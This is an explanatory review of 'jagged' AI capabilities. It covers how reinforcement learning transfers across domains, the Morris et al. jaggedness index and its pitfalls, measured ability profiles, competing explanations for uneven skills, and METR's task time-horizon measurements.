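The averages make the transfer look larger than it probably was. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. The model trained by imitation improved about as much, to 68.6%. The original model may have scored low simply because it failed to give its answers in the required form. The other gains from reinforcement learning were smaller. The score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% on healthcare exam questions and from 69.2% to 70.0% on following instructions.

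*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the form of its answers. The researchers trained a small model to find mathematical counterexamples, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score on one test from 13% to 65%. On another, where the original model already gave its answers in the right form, the score rose only from 83% to 88%. The smaller gain still removed more than a quarter of the errors, and training by imitation alone produced no gain on that test.

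Models' mathematics scores improve after almost any training of this kind. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whether it trained on mathematics or on one of three other subjects. Training on mathematics helped most, and training on puzzles helped least. The similar gains suggest that the training taught the model little new mathematics and mostly helped it use what it had learned in pretraining. Its scores on logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on those subjects.

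*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Mathematics, code and science improved a lot with training in other subjects, but logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training in their own. The paper's explanation is that pretraining text contains less of the second group, so the model has less existing ability for training in other subjects to bring out. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found transfer between mathematics and code, but not from either of them to reasoning that depends on specialist knowledge. This makes sense, since practising mathematics or code doesn't teach a model specialist facts such as the side effects of a drug.

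Some transfer between abilities is harder to explain by shared subject matter. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion weights improved by 21.8% at algebra after training on games, even though it stayed poor at the games.

Training on chat requests may improve a model more broadly than training on mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards from a program that checks answers with rewards from a second model that scores their quality. Training on chat requests with the second model's scores improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. With the answer-checking program, however, gains on open-ended requests levelled off whatever the model was trained on.

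All of these models are small, and transfer might be stronger in models as large as GPT-6 Astra. The progress of the leading models is consistent with that. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But most of the benchmarks that weigh most heavily in the index's general component test mathematics or programming, the subjects that suit reinforcement learning best. So the index could have risen faster even if reinforcement learning had done little for other skills.

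Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has prepared them for, and checking whether the scores still rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

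## How uneven are current systems, and how is it measured?

Researchers need a human baseline for each skill to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. Studies of the general factor don't include one. The word "jagged" comes from an experiment that compared management consultants who had AI with those who didn't.

### Where the term came from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested how much GPT-4 helped 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

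About half of the consultants did 18 product-development tasks that called for creativity, analysis and persuasive writing. The others had to solve a single business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because they thought it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
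| Product tasks, average quality grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem, correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem, average rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster and better at the product tasks. On the business problem, it made them wrong more often, but raters found their answers more coherent. A manager who judged the answers by coherence would have preferred the groups that made more mistakes.

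About 65% of consultants with AI solved the business problem, compared with 84% of those without it. The paper's abstract reports this as "19% less likely", but the difference is in percentage points. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reported a 40% gain in quality on the product tasks in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, but the averages in the later journal version work out to gains of 30% and 34%.

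Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" that divides tasks people find equally hard. AI helps with tasks on one side and does harm on the other, and the consultants in their experiment couldn't easily tell which side a task was on. The experiment is good evidence that people can misjudge this, but it included only one task where AI does harm, chosen for that reason, so it can't show how common such tasks are.

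In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves. His example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within three minutes, pointing out the consultant paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) traced the term's history in *Phrase*, for the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

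Both examples are now out of date. The consultants used a model from 2023, and Mollick wrote in *The Shape of AI*, on One Useful Thing, that very hard mathematics, once famously outside the frontier, had recently moved inside it. Individual failures like these tend to disappear, often within a year or two. To find out whether the unevenness is also disappearing, researchers have to measure many skills the same way across successive models.

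### Turning a profile into one number

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this unevenness in January 2026. The first step is to choose a list of skills. The list could consist of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists usually group into ten to twenty categories. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took this approach in a 2025 definition of AGI. A list of practical skills is also possible but may be too long to manage, since a US Department of Labor database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A third option is to use the tasks that people give to AI, although these change as the models do.

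The researcher then converts all the scores to a common scale, the z-score. For each task, this is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A z-score of 0 means the model matches the human average, and a z-score of −1 means it is one standard deviation below, which is worse than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

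Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores at a cap, C. If C is 3, any z-score above 3 counts as 3 and any below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped z-score for task i and z̄ is the average of these scores. J is 0 when the model has the same clipped z-score on every task, and it can't exceed C.

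Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is the set of grid puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-2.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
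| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. The gap is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model looks smoother. It improved a little at mathematics and a lot at the puzzles.

The example is only an illustration, and the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 shows little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, where even a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so the newer model had little room to score higher. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, entirely because full marks are further above the human average on one test than on the other.

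The two tests also have different human baselines. The people who sit AIME are strong young mathematicians, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the baseline for the puzzles is closer to ordinary adults. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1, both models would be at the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

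J also depends on how many tests of each kind are on the list. If the list had eight more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 without any change in the model. This matters because benchmarks are concentrated on a few subjects.

### What the cap hides

A cap on z-scores prevents a single task from determining the whole index. When nearly all people do a task equally well or equally badly, the human standard deviation is close to zero and the z-score can be enormous. Morris and colleagues admit that any particular cap is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest linking it to something meaningful, such as the level of the best person in a hundred (a z-score of about 2.3) or in a thousand (about 3.1). They also mention a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme scores.

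However, the cap removes some of the differences that people most want to know about. Without a cap, a model with z-scores of 2.5 on one task and 10 on another has a J of 3.75, which is extremely jagged. With a cap of 3, the second score counts as 3 and J falls to 0.25, which is almost smooth. A model that scored above the cap on every task would have a J of exactly 0, even if it was slightly superhuman at persuasion and vastly superhuman at mathematics.

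The index is useful for models that are mostly within the human range, and much less useful for models far beyond it, to the right of Einstein in Yudkowsky's drawing. It would be safer to publish the whole profile and report J both with and without the cap.

### Measured profiles

Mollick describes how a group of scientists tried to map AI's abilities. They found that models were improving rapidly at reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but that their memory, meaning the ability to learn something new and keep it, was improving very little.

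In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 15 abilities related to awareness, such as judging how likely one's own answer is to be right, working out what another person believes, and recognising a harmful request. They tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, on 14,381 questions. They also gave a sample of 153 questions to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers.

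The best model scored 66.8 overall, about the same as the engineers, who scored 66.7. The median model scored 57.9, below even the high-school students, who scored 62.7. The models' weakest areas compared with people were metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and self-awareness. However, part of the gap in self-awareness may come from how Li and colleagues scored people. One test was to recognise one's own writing. Three people in a pilot study got everything right, so the researchers left these questions out of the main study and gave people a score of 100%.

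Li and colleagues also report that scores ranged over 9.44 points on average for the human groups and 45.27 points for the models. These figures appear to show how much the test-takers differ from each other on each ability, so they probably don't directly measure jaggedness, which is how much one test-taker's abilities differ. A set of models that were each equally good at every ability could still have a range of 45 points if some models were much better than others. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human figure comes from the averages of three groups of 12, which hide most of the differences between individuals. The models were tested one by one, and they ranged from a small one with 7 billion weights to GPT-5.

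Correlations between abilities in the same study are stronger evidence of unevenness. Models with higher overall scores did better on most abilities but slightly worse on two: keeping track of which facts they had used to solve a problem, and giving consistent answers to questions such as what their favourite flower is. The first ability is clearly useful, though it isn't obvious that a better model should have a fixed favourite flower.

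Prunty and colleagues tried to measure abilities separately from the tasks that require them. They use the high jump as a comparison: if you know that an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict how they will do at any height, but knowing that they cleared 85% of past jumps is of little use unless you know how high the bars were. The researchers had two language models rate each of 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much it requires various abilities. They then used a statistical model to estimate the level at which each AI system begins to fail. The table gives averages for the six systems.

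| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and imagining actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Reasoning about causes and the uses of things | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 0.29 | 45.8% |

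All six systems were strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and reasoning about objects.

The estimated levels differ far more than the accuracies do. Most questions need several abilities, so the statistical model has to attribute each failure to one of them, and the levels depend on its assumptions about how abilities combine. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems and recovered the shape of their profiles well, but the simulation used the same assumptions. The figure of 5.59 is also above the hardest level on the scale, and no question reached even level 5 for any ability.

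The table also doesn't show how the systems compare with people. Prunty and colleagues designed level 1 so that most adults could manage it and level 5 so that only a small minority could, so a level of 0.29 suggests a weakness by human standards. But they didn't test any people, and they warn that the same level may not be equally demanding for two different abilities.

### Are profiles becoming smoother?

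There is some evidence that ability profiles are becoming smoother. Planning was among the weakest abilities in all six systems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest overall, had a planning level of 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. So the best system was ahead mainly because it had improved at something its rivals were bad at, which makes a profile smoother. Gemini 3 Pro's gain on the grid puzzles is another example.

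But reasoning about objects and their uses remained among the weakest abilities of even the best systems, and Mollick reports little progress in memory. GPT-6 Astra is still far better at mathematics than at everyday vision. These studies also measured different skills, and Prunty and colleagues profiled mostly small or older models. A convincing answer would require testing several generations of leading models on many skills against the same human baselines.

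Measured unevenness may also depend on whether a model is tested with the software people often use alongside it. Prunty and colleagues tested models on their own. A program that records where things are, for example, could make up for a model's weakness at keeping track of hidden objects, so a complete product could have more even abilities than the model inside it. But software tools don't fix every weakness, since GPT-6 Astra stayed far below people on the at-a-glance questions even with them.

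A model can overtake people at everything while staying just as jagged. If its z-scores on two tasks rise from −1 and 2 to 1 and 4, its jaggedness stays the same as long as scores aren't capped, but it has gone from below average on one task to above average on both. Mollick attributes a similar view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI to improve so quickly that even its weakest skills will exceed human ability. Mollick is less sure, because he thinks a few weaknesses, such as memory, might be so hard to fix that AI never fully covers what people can do. They disagree about how fast a model's weakest skills will improve, which a jaggedness index doesn't measure.

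### Uneven compared with whom?

One could object that measurements of jaggedness reflect people more than AI. The average human will always look perfectly smooth when measured against the human average. If GPT-6 Astra were the baseline instead, people would look jagged, because they are excellent at judging gaps between parked cars and very bad at Erdős problems. Karpathy acknowledged this from the start. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes him as writing that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards". Morris and colleagues also accept that the concept is centred on humans.

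The objection is stronger if we compare models with individuals, because averaging over many people removes most of their individual unevenness. Suppose that people's scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly typical of mental tests. About one person in 15 would then have a gap between their two z-scores at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 1.82, but only about one in 400 would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On a long list of such tests, a typical person would have a J of about 0.7. If we ignore the mixed baselines, Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness on these two tests is therefore within the range found among people.

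But the two tests leave out the skills on which models seem strangest. People differ much more in competition mathematics than in everyday perception. If people average 93% on the at-a-glance questions with a standard deviation of 4 points (a made-up figure), GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% is almost ten standard deviations below that average. Hardly any healthy adult combines such a large weakness with a talent for research mathematics. The cap would also hide most of this weakness by counting it as −3.

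Prunty and colleagues explain that this matters for work because employers look for the skills that set applicants apart and assume that all applicants can see, reason and communicate well enough. For example, an interviewer doesn't check whether an accountant understands that a file still exists after someone puts it in a drawer. This assumption is nearly always safe with people, whose unevenness lies mostly in skills that employers know to check. An AI system can be excellent at the specialised part of a job and still lack an ability that nobody thought to test.

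Jaggedness can also be described without using a human average. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that models can do very well on some problems and fail on similar ones, whereas in people one skill often predicts another like it. This pattern is compatible with a strong general factor across models. The description still depends partly on a human point of view, because people have to decide which problems count as similar. But someone who relies on a model needs to know whether success on one problem makes success on the next likely, however people would have scored on either.

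## Why are the profiles uneven?

### Moravec's paradox

A model that can prove theorems but can't judge a parking space seems strange because we expect machines to struggle with whatever we find hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued against this expectation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play good draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

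His explanation, now called Moravec's paradox, was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to produce very good machinery for both. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, so people have little special machinery for it and find it hard even when it takes very little computation. Judging a gap between cars feels easy only because we don't notice how much work our brains do.

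Human difficulty is therefore a poor guide to what today's models will find hard, and the evolutionary age of an ability isn't a reliable one either. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled were worst at knowing that hidden objects still exist, which babies and many animals know. Yet they were strong in social understanding, which is also very old. Models can learn some evolved abilities from what people write, without having to evolve them. To explain which abilities they learn, we have to look at how developers build and train the models.

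### Thin training data

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI progresses quickly where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Pretraining rewards a skill according to how often it helps predict text, and people rarely write down what everyone can see. For example, people have written many pages about the Riemann hypothesis but very few about whether a particular van fits into a particular space.

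GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but four-digit numbers unreliably, which may reflect how often such sums appear in text. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 81 million of four-digit numbers, so any given four-digit sum is much rarer. But longer sums also take more steps, so rarity may not be the whole reason.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) suggests that exposure to information isn't enough for a model to retain it. In a controlled experiment, small networks were trained on boards with four weights spread over five slots, and learned to predict the type of the next board. The prediction depended only on the total in slot 1 and on a hidden switch that earlier boards had turned on or off. After training, a simple classifier could read slot 1's total from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10%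 of the time. The networks had been trained on weights in all five slots but retained mainly the information needed for their predictions.

The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. Misjudged boards clustered near the cutoffs between types. The networks still failed in some cases when given the exact totals, and Tsiokos says the findings have yet to be tested in larger systems.

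If models stayed bad at a skill despite training on unlimited examples of it, that would be evidence against the data explanation. Counting objects in pictures may be such a skill, because a program can draw millions of pictures and label each with the right number. GPT-6 Astra is bad at this kind of counting, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained it on pictures generated this way.

### Rewards that a program can check

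Karpathy thinks the frontier is jagged because programs can verify the results of some tasks more easily than others. Models improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, possibly beyond the best experts, but lag at tasks that need creativity, strategy or common sense. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), he says a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Chess meets all three conditions, unlike raising a child, which meets none.

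This kind of training also tends to favour skills that a model already partly has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that checkable rewards are usually less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison. With 16 attempts per group, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in about 81% of groups, whereas a model with a 0.1% chance will do so in fewer than 2%. A small initial advantage in one skill can therefore grow into a large one.

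The rapid gains in mathematics and code fit Karpathy's account. *Where and What to Reward?* complicates that account, because it reports that small models gained nearly as much when another model scored their chat replies. Its experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail many questions whose answers are easy to check. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) gives the example of a model that is excellent at code and mathematics but gives bad advice on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A program could mark that answer, and it could also mark the at-a-glance visual questions against a key. It probably also matters which checkable tasks developers collect in large numbers,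 and that depends on cost and on what their customers want.

Karpathy's account would be doubtful if a leading model improved greatly at a skill that nobody could score and that no related training could explain. Persuasion isn't a clear counterexample, because researchers can measure changes of opinion and AI's advantage came largely from speed.

### Letters and fine detail

Some failures may come from how software prepares the input for the model. For most language models, software first splits text into tokens, which are often several letters long, and replaces each token with a number. "Strawberry" might become three numbers that stand for "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers don't show how many times the letter r appears, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token indirectly. With pictures, software typically cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list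 of numbers. It may shrink the image first, which can erase a thin line or narrow gap.

Researchers can test this explanation by presenting the same information in a different form. ByT5, a Google model from 2021 that reads text byte by byte, did better than a comparable token-based model on tasks that depend on spelling. Tsiokos gave networks the exact slot totals in two forms. The networks misread at most two of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Both forms contained the same information, so the form of the input can itself cause errors.

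Format probably explains only part of the visual gap. If lost detail were the main problem, tools for looking more closely should have helped GPT-6 Astra more than they did on the at-a-glance questions. The car-wash mistake has nothing to do with spelling or fine detail.

### Thinking that leaves no record

Mineault and colleagues also blame what they call "cognitive dark matter", meaning mental processes that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and few people write down the moment they realise a plan isn't working. A model trained on the finished text learns from the result but not from the process that led to it. The paper's examples include monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy, learning throughout life, inventing explanations, and understanding other people.

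For example, the researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but often included impossible positions. In separate sessions, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback. It kept using the same failing approach, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. This looks like poor self-monitoring, but a single task can't show that missing records of human thought caused it.

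They also surveyed 37 benchmarks from the launches of three models and found that very few tested the abilities on their list. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lowest of the survey's three tiers consists of abilities that AI research has "rarely explored", and it isn't surprising that few benchmarks test those.

Other results don't fit the theory well. Social reasoning is on the list, but social understanding was among the strongest abilities in Prunty and colleagues' profiles, at least on written questions. Mineault and colleagues count ARC-AGI-2 as a test of flexible thinking, but AI quickly passed the human average on it. Reinforcement learning may supply some of the missing process by letting models practise making attempts and correcting them.

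The proposed remedy is to train models on three kinds of data: estimates of hidden mental steps from psychological models, records such as eye movements or people thinking aloud, and brain recordings paired with behaviour. Rewarding correct intermediate steps has already improved models' mathematics, and training audio and video models on brain activity has improved their performance on some language and social tasks. But nobody has shown that such data makes a leading model less jagged. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. A good test would compare a model trained on this data with a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

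### Training as a limited budget

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to describe the neglect of some skills mathematically. They treat each skill as a quantity that depends on the model's weights. Every training step changes the weights slightly, and a skill improves to the extent that the step moves them in a direction that helps it. The skill's "energy share" is its part of the total change across all skills, so the shares add up to one.

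The theory makes three assumptions:

- Skills change smoothly as the weights change.
- No training step makes any of the skills worse.
- The improvement from each unit of energy stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

The second assumption can fail badly. Huan and colleagues' model got much worse at simple tasks when it learned to imitate mathematics solutions.

Shu and Wei's proof that uneven energy leads to uneven skills has a gap. Suppose that early training puts 80 units of energy into skill A, when each unit adds a quarter of a point, and later training puts 20 units into skill B, when each unit adds a full point. Both skills gain 20 points, so the variance of the gains is zero. Under their theorem, it should be at least about 56, apart from an error term that shrinks with smaller training steps. The result would hold if a unit of energy always had the same effect, but it would then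 come close to restating its premise, because the energy shares are calculated from how much each skill changes.

The theory is more useful for explaining why some skills get so little energy. A skill that helps only with a part of the training goal weighted at 0.01 improves about a hundredth as fast as it would at full weight. If the total amount of training is fixed, more training on one skill also leaves less for the others, unless the skills overlap. Mathematics and code seem to overlap, since training on either one can improve the other.

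Shu and Wei make five predictions but test none of them. One is that adding a training goal for a neglected skill will revive it. This has some indirect support, because small models barely improved at logic and puzzles until they were trained on those tasks, but almost any theory of learning would predict that. Stronger evidence would be that uneven energy early in training predicts later unevenness in skills better than model size does.

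Tsiokos found that training for one purpose can damage another ability. A network that had calculated every slot total exactly began to make mistakes after a single update aimed at better predictions. It stayed exact when Tsiokos blocked the training signal that came from the predictions. He doesn't claim that this confirms Shu and Wei's explanation.

### Gaps that users can't see

A model can also answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same. The economist Joshua Gans offers an explanation in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He assumes that tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and that the correct answer changes along the line in a random, jittery way. The model knows the answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible guesses in between. Users know roughly how good the model is on average, but not where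 those points are.

The expected squared error on a task is ab/(a + b), where a and b are the distances to the nearest known point on each side. In the middle of a gap of length 2 this is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, users meet more of a model's errors than they would expect from a benchmark that counts every gap equally. If the known points are scattered at random, as Gans assumes, the average error users meet is exactly twice what such a benchmark would show.

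Doubling the density of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In this model, a bigger AI system makes smaller errors but stays just as jagged in relative terms. This assumes that new knowledge is spread in the same way as the old. If a developer instead put three new pylons in each 8-metre span, every span would be 2 metres long. Gans discusses this kind of improvement separately and calls it "regularity".

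Random gaps also can't easily explain why all six of Prunty and colleagues' systems were weak at planning and at reasoning about objects. Gans acknowledges that knowledge may be denser in some areas than in others, which would create lasting weak spots. But then something else, such as training data or rewards, must explain the difference in density.

His account of users is more distinctive. Someone who can safely cross only spans shorter than 6 metres could use the bridge's short spans if they could see the pylons, but should otherwise stay off it. Users who have learned not to use AI for a task may also never discover that a newer model does it well.

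These predictions haven't been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 577 people could use AI to generate diagrams. The AI made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. They seem to have reacted to how often the AI failed rather than to how strange its failures were.

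### More training or a new method?

Weaknesses caused by gaps in data and rewards are the ones ordinary training is most likely to fix. Shu and Wei think some lasting weaknesses may come from neglect rather than from any basic limit. Mollick, in One Useful Thing, expects AI companies to concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, so that progress comes in sudden jumps. He gives the example of presentation slides, which were awkward to make while models had to write code for each one. Once Google's image generator became good enough at text and layout, Google's software could draw the slides directly.

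Karpathy is less confident about skills that programs can't check. He thinks these skills have to emerge from training on other things or come from weaker methods such as imitation. Better scoring models might help, as the small-model experiments suggest, but a scoring model can reward only the qualities it can detect.

Fixing problems with input formats depends more on changing the design than on adding examples. A model that reads individual letters or more detailed pictures has much longer inputs to process, so developers have to weigh the benefit against the extra computation. Mineault and colleagues want a new kind of data but would keep today's general training methods. They contrast this with attempts to fill the gaps through new architectures. They also admit that conventional research might solve the problem before neuroscience can help.

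Lasting memory is the clearest example of a weakness that may need a new method. Mollick doubts it will be easy to fix and notes that many companies are already working on it. Everyday vision is harder to classify because outsiders can't tell whether developers have tried hard to fix it and failed or have mostly worked on other things.

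## How well do current systems handle long tasks?

A model that can't retain what it learns should have the most trouble with long tasks, where it has to remember what it has already tried and notice when a plan isn't working. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model is typically several times faster when it succeeds.

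### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. The model then attempts each task about six times, with software that lets it use tools. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

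P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

The human times are approximate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are probably too long, because the contractors know much less about the project than someone who works on it every day. A two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. But the times exclude failed attempts, which could make hard tasks look shorter than they are if the slowest people are the ones who give up.

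### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
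| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | None given |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models in January on a larger set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current figures differ somewhat from these. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that in February, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

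The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. The rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's previous set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the later period, and switching to the new set and new testing software raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%.

Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the early progress from GPT-4 fell within this easier range, but the progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet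 did not.

The latest figures are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. To locate a model's horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the estimate for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and we can't use it to work out how much the model improved on Opus 4.6.

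In November METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

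### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, argues that the public alarm about Mythos Preview was misplaced. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models would have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the bar were 80% or 95%. This is a serious objection for work that nobody checks, since an employer wouldn't keep a programmer whose code failed half the time.

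How much shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon depends on how failures happen. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account in which longer tasks have more steps, and any step could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of human working time, the success rate falls exponentially with task length. A model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then always about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8.

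On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's account predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The table compares Ord's prediction with a METR-style curve through the two measured points.

| Time a person needs | Success if failure is equally likely every minute | Success on the curve through the measured points |
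|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
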